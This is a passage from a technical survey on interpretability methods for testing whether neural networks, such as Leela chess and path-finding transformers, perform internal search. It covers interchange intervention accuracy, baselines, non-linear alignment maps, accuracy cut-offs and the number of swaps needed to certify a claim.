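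A newer Leela network can make a similar mistake. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where it gives an immediate checkmate a 28.8% probability and another move 35.8%. The paper traces this to too much weight on defense. The example supports the idea of a safety preference, but it adds little about search, since finding a checkmate in one move takes hardly any look-ahead.

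When the network chooses the safe move in these positions, it makes a mistake by the standard of its own training. Leela's policy network is trained to match the results of the external tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move on average. Yet the last layer usually helps. On solved puzzles, the output after layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final output in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 77.5% on forgotten ones.

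One possible explanation is that the look-ahead is uncertain. The part of the network that predicts the result of the game gives the player an average 21.6% chance of winning in the forgotten positions, but 75.6% once the winning move has been played. If the network can only partly predict that a sacrifice will work, discounting the sacrifice makes sense, because most such moves lose material for nothing. The safety preference would then correct for an unreliable search, and the forgotten puzzles would be the cases in which that correction is wrong.

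### Two meanings of "searcher"

These puzzles count against calling Leela a searcher if "searcher" means a network whose output is determined by search, but not if it means a network that contains a working search process.

The case for the stricter meaning is that a label should help us predict what a network will do. If we predicted that Leela plays the move its look-ahead supports, we would be wrong on every forgotten puzzle where look-ahead supports the solution. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could often redirect a box by editing the plan. The stricter meaning also makes it harder to tell which solved puzzles count as search, because a heuristic might have chosen the winning move on some of them without help from look-ahead.

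The argument for the looser meaning is that an overruled search is still a search. If a chess program searched thousands of positions and then rejected any move that gave up a piece, we would say that it searches and has a rule against sacrifices. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also depends on internal structure. What the network computes but doesn't play matters in practice too. Anyone who judged Leela's abilities by its final answers would conclude that it can't find these sacrifices, although a single intervention at layer 13 makes it play most of them.

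The looser meaning still needs a limit, or it would include a network that searched and never used the result. A reasonable minimum is that changing the search result must change the scores of the possible answers, even if the top answer stays the same. Leela seems to meet this condition in most of the forgotten puzzles suitable for testing. In the earlier terminology, it is a blended mixture on those puzzles, with more weight on the heuristic part.

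The two sides can agree on all these facts about Leela. It would be clearer to report separately the positions where look-ahead affects the scores and those where it decides the move.

### Reading the final move or an earlier one

The two meanings lead to different interchange tests. The chess studies mostly measured changes in log-odds, not interchange accuracy, so the following example is invented. The causal model has one variable, M, which is the move that look-ahead supports, and the model outputs M. The source position must be nearly identical to the base position because the move it supplies must be legal in both.

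Suppose that on the base position, look-ahead adds 3 points to a sacrifice, A, and the late layers add 4 points to a quiet move, Q. The network plays Q. We swap in the look-ahead result from a source position, which moves the 3 points from A to another move. The table shows what happens if that move is a second sacrifice, B, or a quiet move, C, to which the late layers also add 2 points.

| Move that look-ahead supports in the source | Search model predicts | Move read before the late layers | Final move |
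|---|---|---|---|
| B, a sacrifice | B | B | Q |
| C, a quiet move | C | C | C |

A test that scores only the final move counts the swap of B as a failure. This is correct on the stricter meaning, because search didn't decide the move. On the looser meaning it is a false negative, because the swap changed the search result as predicted and the late layers then overrode it. The score also depends on the investigator's choice of sources, since the network looks more like a searcher when they contain more quiet moves.

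Reading the move earlier fixes this in the example, but it would not necessarily raise the score in Leela. According to figures from Sandmann and colleagues, the earlier readout is right less often overall, even without any swap.

| Where the move is read | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 13 | 76.7% | 43.7% | 68% |
| Final output | 100% | 0% | 73% |

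The bottom row follows from how the researchers defined the sets. The earlier readout recovers many forgotten puzzles but loses almost a quarter of the solved ones, so the combined figure falls. An investigator could avoid the loss by reading each puzzle at whichever layer gives the right move, but the score would then be 100% by construction. The investigator has to use the same layer for every input and should choose it before running the swaps. The swap also has to happen well before the readout.

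Another option is to keep the final output and add the safety preference to the causal model, so that the output is the move with the highest total of look-ahead and safety points. This model correctly predicts Q after the swap of B, but it also predicts Q before the swap, so the pair is no longer impactful. The useful sources are those like C, for which the new total changes the predicted move. A high score on such pairs would support the claim that the network contains a search, and the model would specify when the safety preference overrules that search.

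The common precaution described earlier is to drop the inputs that the network gets wrong. Here, that would remove every forgotten puzzle. The final-output score would look better, and nobody would notice that the late layers can overrule the search.

### From puzzles to ordinary play

Jenner and colleagues show that Leela can look ahead, but they do not claim that it does so in every position. They kept only the 2.5% of the original puzzles that were most likely to require look-ahead, so their findings do not show how much of Leela's play depends on it.

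The rate of forgetting also depends on how the puzzles were selected. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the combined solved and forgotten sets. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the reported effects of steering imply that only about 450, or 4.5%, were forgotten. Even this set contains only positions with one clearly winning move. In most positions in a real game, several moves are acceptable, and look-ahead and the safety preference may well favor the same one. The large gain in playing strength between layer 13 and the final output suggests that the last layer improves the network's moves far more often than it makes them worse.

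An investigator could estimate how often look-ahead decides a move in ordinary play by sampling positions from complete games, damaging the network's information about the line it would play, and counting how often its chosen move changes. The existing tests would need to be adapted somewhat, because they rely on a single best line, which many ordinary positions don't have.

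## What an interchange accuracy score must be compared with

An IIA score for a search algorithm is informative only when compared with the score the same swaps would give if the network didn't search, or if the swapped part didn't matter. In the small tree, the dead-end network scored 0.67 for the climb without using the goal, so an IIA of 0.70 doesn't by itself show that a network searches most of the time.

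### Swaps that do nothing

As the inert subspace in the Boolean task showed, a swap that does nothing still succeeds whenever the causal model predicts no change and the network answers the base input correctly. Write r for the share of impactful pairs, those where the model predicts a change. Then

IIA = r·a(change) + (1 − r)·a(no change)

where a(change) and a(no change) are the success rates on the two kinds of pair. An inert location scores 1 − r. If half the pairs are impactful and all the others succeed, an IIA of 0.70 means that only 40% of the impactful swaps worked, since 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70.

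That 40% is a minimum. If the swaps succeed on only 70% of the no-change pairs, the same IIA implies a 70% success rate on the impactful pairs. Swaps at the first location, where all the no-change pairs succeed, usually have no effect, while swaps at the second have an effect but often the wrong one. An investigator needs both success rates to distinguish the two locations.

The correction also depends on the number of possible answers. If pairs are drawn at random and all answers are equally common, an inert location scores 0.50 with two answers and 0.10 with ten. With ten answers, an IIA of 0.70 implies an accuracy of at least 67% on impactful pairs.

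Scoring only the swaps that should change the answer can also change how a published comparison looks. In the quantity comparisons of Sasaki and colleagues, half the swaps should have changed the answer, and the causal model based on differences scored higher than the one based on a common scale. If all the other swaps succeeded for both models, the gap between the models on the swaps that should have changed the answer is twice the gap in their overall scores.

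Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing pairs selectively. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), which examines how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, uses only pairs whose predicted output differs from the original. Geiger and colleagues (2021) reported success rates for individual locations only on swaps that should change the output. This restriction rules out inert locations, but not locations that transfer too much.

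### Swaps that transfer the whole answer

The trivial model, whose only variable is the final answer, predicts that every swap will make the network give the source input's answer. This model scored perfectly at every layer of the GPT-2 model that Pîslar and colleagues trained to add three numbers, including early layers that still held the numbers separately. The swapped subspace had 256 dimensions, enough to hold everything about the three numbers that affected the answer, so swapping it had the same effect as swapping the total.

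The useful pairs here are those for which the search model predicts neither the base's answer nor the source's. In the addition example from the start, the base 1, 2, 3 gives 6 and the source 4, 5, 6 gives 15, but replacing the base's sum of the first two numbers with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. Impactful pairs don't help, because the trivial model passes those as well.

Path-finding needs slightly taller trees for this. In both trees below, the network is at node 1 and the goal is node 5:

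```
  Base          Source
    1              1
   / \            / \
  2   3          6   7
      |          |
      4          2
      |          |
      5          5
```

The right answer is 3 in the base and 6 in the source. Let the swapped variable be P1, the node one edge above the goal, which is 4 in the base and 2 in the source. If the network receives 2 and continues climbing the base tree, it finds that node 2 is a child of the current node and answers 2.

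| What the swapped part carries | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 3 |
| The goal | 3 |
| The finished answer, or everything about the source | 6 |
| P1 | 2 |

A real network might be unable to output 6, which isn't in the base tree, but there is no particular reason to expect it to output 2 instead.

No-change pairs are useful for the same purpose when the source has the same P1 as the base but a different answer. The search model then predicts no change, but a location that transfers the whole answer will change the output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the choice of source inputs largely defines what such an experiment tests. The same location in the same network can therefore score very differently on two reasonable-looking sets of pairs.

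### How much of the score comes from the alignment

Distributed alignment search only rotates the network's activity. A more flexible map, which could also bend and stretch the activity, would usually score higher. But a flexible enough map could compute the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen. If the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

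- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so each layer's activity identifies the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably arranged, for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof covers interchange interventions. As in distributed alignment search, each swap mixes coordinates from the base and the source, and the map then translates the mixture back into network activity. The mixed coordinates usually don't correspond to any real input, and they identify both the base and the source. An unrestricted map can therefore act, in effect, as a lookup table that sends each mixture to a pattern of activity that produces the predicted answer.

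The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely lose no information, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

#### Random networks that pass

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. In their first task, described earlier, a small network decides whether two pairs of objects match. The IIA for an algorithm that first checks each pair fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm.

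The language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps achieved near-perfect scores for this algorithm on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on it at every stage of training, including the start.

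Other methods have similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

To interpret an interchange accuracy score, researchers should repeat the search for an alignment on an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map and the same pairs. If the trained network scores 0.90 and the untrained one 0.85, the map could account for nearly all of the trained network's score. Geiger and colleagues included such a baseline in 2021, a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned on their task.

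#### Linear maps and what they can miss

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations of distributed alignment search. The evidence for this restriction is reasonably good. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's success at the task. There is also a reason to expect linear storage, since later parts of a system can easily read information that is stored linearly (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

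But the restriction to linear maps assumes something about how the network stores its variables, which is one of the questions under study. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Separating the symbols at different positions then requires a non-linear map. If a path-finding network stored the nodes of its climb in the same way, a researcher who tried only linear maps would wrongly conclude that it doesn't climb. When they wrote, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so this risk may be small for such models. It is harder to dismiss for small networks trained on a single task, which provide much of the evidence about search.

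Geiger, Harding and Icard would rather judge an alignment by what it predicts. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map makes the swaps work, but argue that this explains something interesting only if it also helps predict what the network will do in new circumstances. One experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this test. A non-linear map fitted to pairs containing some names had low IIA on pairs containing different names. An investigator studying path-finding could likewise fit the alignment on trees that use some node numbers and test it on trees that use others. Holding back some of the original pairs would be too easy a test, since the non-linear maps did generalise to new inputs of the same kind.

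### Variables that the network stores but doesn't use

Linear maps have a different weakness, described in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A network's activity can differ between inputs along one direction according to some feature, without the network using that difference for the task. Moving the activity along a second direction changes the output. A linear map can turn a difference along the first direction into a change along the second, so the swaps work as if the feature controlled the output.

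They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, a verb is singular if its subject is a man and plural if its subject is a woman. In the language model Pythia-1b, they found an alignment under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number, even in sentences that weren't used to fit the alignment. The alignment was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it added a linear transformation of two coordinates.

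A more plausible explanation than that rule was proposed for Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one, so removing the carry should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. Removing the two dimensions it found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If all final digits are equally common, 45% of such sums need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the network relied on that variable. The paper acknowledges that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but this is still strong evidence that Llama doesn't depend on those two dimensions.

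Plain rotations did worse at finding these false variables, which favours standard distributed alignment search. This is probably because a rotation can't amplify a small difference between inputs into the larger change needed to alter the output. Rotations can still find false variables, though, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for them under stricter conditions.

A path-finding network could have the same problem. Suppose it records which child lies above the goal, but chooses its next step by avoiding dead ends. A map that connects the unused record to the network's choice would make the swaps that test for search succeed. Removing the subspace is a useful but imperfect check, because it might also remove a direction that the heuristic needs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore also compared the directions. In the two false cases, ordinary inputs differed along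 one direction, while the output changed along another at right angles to it. For genuine subject-verb agreement, a single direction could account for both.

### A heuristic tested on the same pairs

The last comparison is with a rival explanation. In the small tree from earlier, node 1 is the current node, and nodes 4 and 5 are both under either node 2 or node 3. The goal can be any node from 2 to 5, so there are eight inputs and 64 ordered pairs of base and source. After a swap, the search model predicts the source's C, the child that lies above the goal, while the heuristic model predicts the source's D, the child that isn't a dead end.

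C and D differ for only two of the eight sources: goal 2 when nodes 4 and 5 are under node 3, and goal 3 when they are under node 2. The table shows how often the swaps agree with the search model in a network that carries C at the swapped location and in one that carries D there.

| Pairs | Number | Network that climbs | Dead-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Impactful pairs | 32 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
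| Pairs on which the two models disagree | 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Keeping only impactful pairs doesn't lower the dead-end network's score, because the heuristic also predicts most of those changes. For the same reason, the network that climbs scores 0.75 for the heuristic model. The 48 pairs on which the models agree don't support one explanation over the other.

Suppose a third network scores 0.91 for search, or 58 successes out of 64. If all 48 shared predictions succeed, only 10 of the 16 decisive swaps support search. The other six support the heuristic, since there are only two possible answers. This 10-to-6 split is much weaker evidence of search than a score of 0.91 suggests.

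In these small trees, all 16 decisive pairs use a source that the dead-end rule gets wrong, so an ordinary test of the network's answers could have ruled this heuristic out. Swaps are more useful for testing a heuristic that gives the right answer on both inputs, as the dead-end rule does on a pair of the taller trees shown earlier. Search and the dead-end rule both answer 3 in the base and 6 in the source, but swapping P1 should give 2, while swapping the heuristic's choice should give 6. The common precaution of dropping inputs that the network gets wrong would not remove this pair.

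Gur-Arieh and colleagues built their whole dataset this way for their three retrieval mechanisms. The three predictions differ from each other and from the original answer, so an inert location can't be mistaken for any of the mechanisms. The item each mechanism points to can also be anywhere in the list, so a fixed preference for one position wouldn't consistently match any mechanism's predictions.

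The rival model's alignment must also be equally flexible. Sasaki and colleagues gave each of their causal models 1,024 dimensions in total, divided evenly among its variables, and trained each alignment on 20,000 examples. If the search model had been given 1,024 dimensions and the heuristic model 64, a higher score for the search model might have reflected only its larger subspace.

Showing that a search model scores higher than one heuristic doesn't rule out other heuristics, including versions of the first with added rules for its exceptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against explicit and meaningful alternatives. The most demanding alternative here is the best heuristic anyone can find that matches the network's answers without interventions, including its mistakes.

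### Several explanations that all pass

Even a perfect interchange accuracy score, compared with the scores of good rivals, may not identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this in networks that are small enough to search exhaustively and that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These methods use different intermediate variables, so they are different causal models.

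In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both reached an IIA of 1. Together, the algorithms had 159 distinct alignments with a perfect score, not counting those that merely restricted a broader alignment. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, but only up to about four tasks.

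XOR is an extreme case because its two inputs have only four combinations, so an algorithm has few chances to fail. Path-finding allows far more distinct swaps, which should rule out more candidates. The researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem. But a circuit only has to reproduce the network's outputs, which is an easier test than interchange interventions.

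Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either. The paper questions whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node, and in its experiments, choosing the simplest didn't single out one explanation. It also considers a more relaxed view, that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts and controls the network well.

The relaxed view is often enough to decide whether a network searches. Suppose two explanations, a climb from the goal and a search from both ends, pass all the same swaps. We don't know which one the network runs, but it searches either way. The label is in doubt only when an explanation without search passes too. So an investigator who wants to call a network a searcher has to try hard to find a non-search explanation that works, but doesn't have to identify a unique algorithm.

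### What to report with the score

The following table uses invented figures to show how a report on a path-finding network might look. Both networks have an overall IIA of 0.85 for the climb, and half of the pairs are impactful.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Impactful pairs | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| No-change pairs | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Pairs where search predicts neither the base's nor the source's answer | 0.78 | 0.10 |
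| Pairs where search and the best heuristic disagree | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Overall IIA on trees with node numbers not used in the fit | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Overall IIA of an untrained copy, with the same kind of map | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Path-finding accuracy before and after removing the subspace | 99%, then 58% | 99%, then 98% |

The investigator should also state how many pairs each row contains, because a set of ordinary random trees may include very few that separate search from a good heuristic. All the rows for a network should use the same location and subspace size, chosen before the final test.

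Only network A's score is good evidence that the climb contributes to the network's answers. Network B scores higher on no-change pairs and gets a seemingly respectable 0.70 on impactful pairs, but its swaps mostly fail where search makes a distinctive prediction. The map also does almost as well on an untrained network, and the trained network barely depends on the subspace.

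## How high the accuracy must be, and on which inputs

Suppose a path-finding network passes all these checks, and of the swaps that should change its answer, 80% change it as the search algorithm predicts. Researchers don't agree on whether 80% is enough to call the network a searcher. They also rarely discuss which inputs to measure this percentage on, though that choice matters at least as much.

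### Cut-offs in use

Several papers on swap experiments set a minimum accuracy. For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The price of knowing how a network computes*) look for the smallest set of attention heads that carries a network's answer. They count a set as sufficient if the success rate of swaps at those heads is above a chosen cut-off.

| Source | Quantity | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Pîslar and colleagues | IIA on the inputs assigned to a causal model | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1 |
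| *Bucketing the Good Apples* | Share of input pairs in a region for which the swap works in both directions | 0.98 |
| He and colleagues | Share of swaps after which the network prefers the source's answer | Mainly 0.90 and 0.95 |
| Asiaee | IIA of a simplified network | 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 |

None of these papers' cut-offs comes from a study of search or is derived from what a search algorithm is. *Bucketing the Good Apples* accepts less than 1 because a few failed swaps would otherwise break up a coherent region, and because an exact search takes more computation. But these reasons would support 0.95 just as well as 0.98, and the paper mentions 0.9 as a possible value. Pîslar and colleagues use four values to see how much a causal model can cover at each, without recommending one.

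The numbers in the table also measure different things. A density of 0.98 means that both swaps succeed for 98% of pairs. For the other 2%, one swap may still succeed, so the IIA lies between 0.98 and 0.99. The circuit score of He and colleagues is higher for a location that transfers the finished answer, but a test for search has to exclude such locations, so an investigator can't apply their 0.90 to a climb through a tree.

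Any cut-off also turns a gradual change into a sudden one. He and colleagues tracked how a small language model, Pythia-160m, completed sentences with the right name as it trained. Its accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which its best single head was enough to produce the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. With a cut-off of 90%, the claim "one head is enough" was true at the peak and false at the end, so it must have become false at some point where the network itself hardly changed.

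### Search studies measure different things

A shared cut-off would also need a shared measure, but the main studies of search don't use one. None of the results below is an IIA.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues, paths in trees | Recovered loss after swaps that should change nothing | Close to 1 on paths of up to five edges |
| Saparov and colleagues, paths in graphs | Share of inputs for which a complete series of merges leads to the answer | Almost all |
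| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Fall in the log-odds of the winning move after a damaging swap | 1.88 on average at the third move's square |
| Ye and colleagues, connectivity | Share of node pairs classified correctly, without swaps | At least 99% up to the distance set by depth |

No formula converts one of these measures into another. For example, if a network still answers correctly after 98 of 100 swaps, its recovered loss also depends on how wrong it is in the two failures. Suppose its loss is 0.01 on each correct answer, as it was before the swaps, and a uniform guess has a loss of 3.56. The recovered loss is 0.996 if the network gives the right answer a probability of 49% in both failures, but 0.94 if it is confidently wrong, with a loss of 10 each time.

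Log-odds are even harder to convert. A fall of 1.88 will often change the network's move if that move had a probability of 50%, but a move at 99% falls only to 94% and stays the network's choice. In the forgotten chess puzzle described earlier, removing one attention entry caused a similar fall for the winning capture, which already had a low probability. Because the network already preferred another move, an IIA based on the final move would not detect this effect, whereas Sandmann and colleagues point out that log-odds remain meaningful for such residual probabilities.

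The share of inputs explained can't be converted into an accuracy either, because it ignores any heuristic that runs alongside the search. A network could score 100% on this measure and still fail many of the swaps on which the search and the heuristic disagree.

The results "close to 100%" for trees and "almost all" for graphs don't show that the two networks are equally good examples of search. To compare them, investigators would have to run the same kind of swap on both, with a search model suited to each.

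### The test inputs can decide the verdict

Even with a single measure, the mix of inputs can move a network across any cut-off. In the earlier example of a network with a search region, every swap succeeds between two short paths and one in five succeeds otherwise. If a share q of the test inputs are short, the formula for its IIA reduces to

IIA = 0.2 + 0.8·q²

The table shows what share of short paths is enough to reach each cut-off.

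| Cut-off | Share of short paths needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% |
| 0.90 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 97% |
| 0.98 | 99% |

The same network scores 0.40 when there are equal numbers of short and long paths. An investigator who samples random graphs may unintentionally get a mix that raises the score, because few random graphs require a long search.

The choice of swaps can matter just as much. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then built simplified versions that kept some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. In each test, a random selection of the kept units took their values from another image, and the simplified network passed if it still gave the same answer as the original. The table shows the IIA of two simplified networks with 256 units when each unit had a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

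| How the simplified network was built | 10% of units swapped | 50% of units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units and adjust the next layer | 0.984 | 0.559 |

Both simplified networks score well above a 0.90 cut-off under mild swaps and below it under severe ones. Both results are valid because the two kinds of swap test different things. Severe swaps can also create combinations of activity that no real image produces, so failing under them may matter less for predicting ordinary behaviour.

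For path-finding, swapping one node of the climb is a weaker test than swapping several at once. An investigator should therefore report the distributions of both swaps and path lengths. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a few intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

### Four standards for calling a network a searcher

Researchers have not proposed a standard specifically for the label "searcher", but their methods suggest four. These standards can disagree about the same network.

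One option is to report a curve of coverage against accuracy instead of setting a cut-off. Pîslar and colleagues do this for their combined causal models, though their tasks were arithmetic and logic. They ask whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or could be completely misleading, so they measure how many inputs a hypothesis can cover at each level of accuracy. The curve keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards, and readers can use it whether they need an accuracy of 0.95 or 0.80.

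The curve has two drawbacks. It depends on the mix of test inputs, since coverage is a share of those inputs. It also doesn't settle whether a network is a searcher, which people still have to decide if they use a definition such as that of Hubinger and colleagues, under which a system either searches internally or doesn't.

Another standard is near-perfect accuracy on a region of inputs that the investigator fixes beforehand. No source requires this for calling a network a searcher, but several contain parts of it. Brinkmann and colleagues connect the region to the number of layers, as do Ye and colleagues, who measure only the network's answers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* requires near-perfect swaps, but it chooses the region after seeing which swaps work.

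Fixing the region in advance prevents an investigator from selecting only the inputs on which the search hypothesis succeeds. It also makes a high cut-off easier to justify. If the network runs the algorithm throughout the region, only noise and ordinary mistakes should cause failures. An investigator can estimate how often these occur by swapping between inputs that should have identical values at the chosen location. If 1% of those swaps change the answer, the search hypothesis can be expected to reach a success rate of at most about 0.99, and a rate of 0.90 would leave many failures unexplained. The region must still include paths that require several steps.

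A third standard is that the search explanation must be clearly more accurate than a rival heuristic explanation. Asiaee describes how to check this by testing both explanations on the same inputs and interventions, recording the difference in their scores each time, and continuing until the interval for the average difference excludes zero. Because both explanations are tested on the same hard and easy cases, this usually takes fewer tests than estimating each score separately. Asiaee offers it as a general method for comparing explanations, not as a test for search.

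A search model can beat a heuristic by a real margin and still be too inaccurate to justify calling the network a searcher. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two simplified networks differed by 3.3 percentage points. One valid method had an uncertainty of ±6.7 points, which left the result inconclusive. A more efficient method reduced the uncertainty to ±1.6 points and showed that the difference was real, but both networks had an IIA below 0.60. A search model that scores 0.45 clearly beats a heuristic that scores 0.20, but it still fails to predict most swaps.

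The last standard is high accuracy on long or difficult instances where heuristics fail. Jenner and colleagues come closest, since they kept only puzzles that a weaker network got wrong. Saparov and colleagues built their balanced graphs for a similar reason. Success on such inputs is particularly good evidence of search because the simplest alternatives can't explain it. But neither group sets a minimum accuracy for calling a network a searcher.

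This standard can be too strict as a requirement for the label. Any network with a fixed number of layers will fail on long enough instances. Cruz found that damaging information about the seventh move in a chess line had a small effect, and concluded that seven moves was probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A test using only lines of nine or more moves would probably have found no look-ahead, even though the network looks ahead on shorter lines.

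Path length is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the dead-end rule succeeded on long paths in 16-node trees. The most useful inputs are near the edge of the network's expected range and have wrong branches as long as the right one.

These points favour basing the label on a region fixed beforehand, as long as the region includes such instances and search clearly beats the best heuristic there. The label should then name the region.

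### The cost of certifying a claim

Whichever standard an investigator uses, the measured score is only an estimate from a finite number of swaps. He and colleagues prove a lower limit on how many a reliable conclusion requires. They consider procedures that may stop at any time and assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. If such a procedure is sure to assert a true claim eventually, then it needs, on average, at least

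log(1/α) / D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. D* is the information that one trial provides, on average, for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false.

The simplest case is one location that the investigator chose in advance, with a cut-off of 0.90 and α = 0.05. Suppose swaps there really succeed 92% of the time. The most similar network for which the claim is false has a success rate of 90%. Each swap shifts the evidence between the two:

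- A success is 0.92/0.90 = 1.022 times as likely at a rate of 92% as at 90%.
- A failure is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 times as likely.

The investigator multiplies these ratios as the swaps come in, and needs a product of 1/α = 20. On average, the logarithm of the product grows by

D* = 0.92·log(0.92/0.90) + 0.08·log(0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.00237

per swap. Since log 20 is about 3.00, the limit is about 1,265 swaps. If the true rate is 0.98, each swap provides over twenty times as much information, and the limit falls to about 58.

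| True success rate | Information per swap | Minimum average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.0006 | 5,230 |
| 0.92 | 0.0024 | 1,265 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 0.98 | 0.0513 | 58 |

When the true rate is close to the cut-off, the number of swaps needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap from two points to one takes about four times as many. Practical methods need more than the minimum. In simulated audits of ten training runs of Pythia-160m, the median number of swaps was 2.3 times the minimum. At that ratio, an audit would need about 2,900 swaps if the true rate were 0.92.

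Asiaee's experiments give similar figures. For the merged network, with an estimated IIA of 0.984, an efficient method needed 93 tests to certify that the true value was at least 0.90 and 342 to certify at least 0.95. For the same two thresholds, the formula of He and colleagues gives minimums of about 51 and 183 tests. A simpler method, which ignores how little the results vary, needed 1,219 and 9,849.

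#### What goes wrong with 100 prompts

Many investigators skip this step and accept the claim if the success rate on a batch of prompts is above the cut-off. He and colleagues tried this on six versions of GPT-2, using claims that were false because the true success rate was half a percentage point below the cut-off. They accepted these false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. With their own procedure, they accepted none in 3,600 audits.

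The 38% isn't surprising, because a single location with a true success rate of 0.895 will produce at least 91 successes in 100 swaps about 39% of the time. An investigator who fixes the number of swaps at 100 in advance and wants at most a 5% risk of error needs at least 96 successes to conclude that the true rate is above 0.90. An investigator who checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look favourable needs a method designed for that, such as those of Asiaee or He and colleagues.

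#### Showing that search stops costs more

How much testing a claim needs also depends on its form. One successful set is enough to show that some small set of heads carries this variable, but showing that no small set does requires ruling out every candidate. In larger language models, He and colleagues needed about a thousand swaps to rule out all single heads, but between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all pairs.

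For a network that searches on only some inputs, it is much easier to establish that it searches on paths of up to six edges than that it stops searching after six. An investigator can show that the network carries the third node of the climb on short paths by finding one location where the swaps work. Showing that it carries this node nowhere on long paths means excluding every location and combination of locations, and there are infinitely many to exclude once learned subspaces are included. To support the claim that the network stops searching, an investigator usually has to find what it does instead.

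#### When more swaps can't help

An experiment can't certify a claim if a network for which the claim is false would respond in the same way to every swap. D* is then zero, and more data of the same kind provides no evidence. This happens when an investigator uses only pairs on which the climb and the dead-end rule predict the same answer. Asiaee similarly warns that a certified score doesn't guarantee that the measure captures the mechanism.

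An investigator can estimate before starting how many swaps an audit will need. In one study, researchers ran a pilot on seven language models, then registered their claims, the sets of heads to test and the predicted number of swaps. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. The number of swaps fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, compared with the 80% that the range was designed to contain.

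### A worked report for an imagined network

In an imaginary example, an investigator studies a seven-layer network that finds paths in trees. Based on the architecture and a small pilot, the investigator expects the network to climb one edge per layer after the first, so its limit should be six edges. Before the main experiment, the investigator registers the claim that swaps succeed more than 95% of the time on paths of three to six edges. If the true rate is 98%, the minimum number of swaps is about 247, and 2.3 times that is about 570. The investigator decides to run 800 swaps on these paths and another 800 on longer ones.

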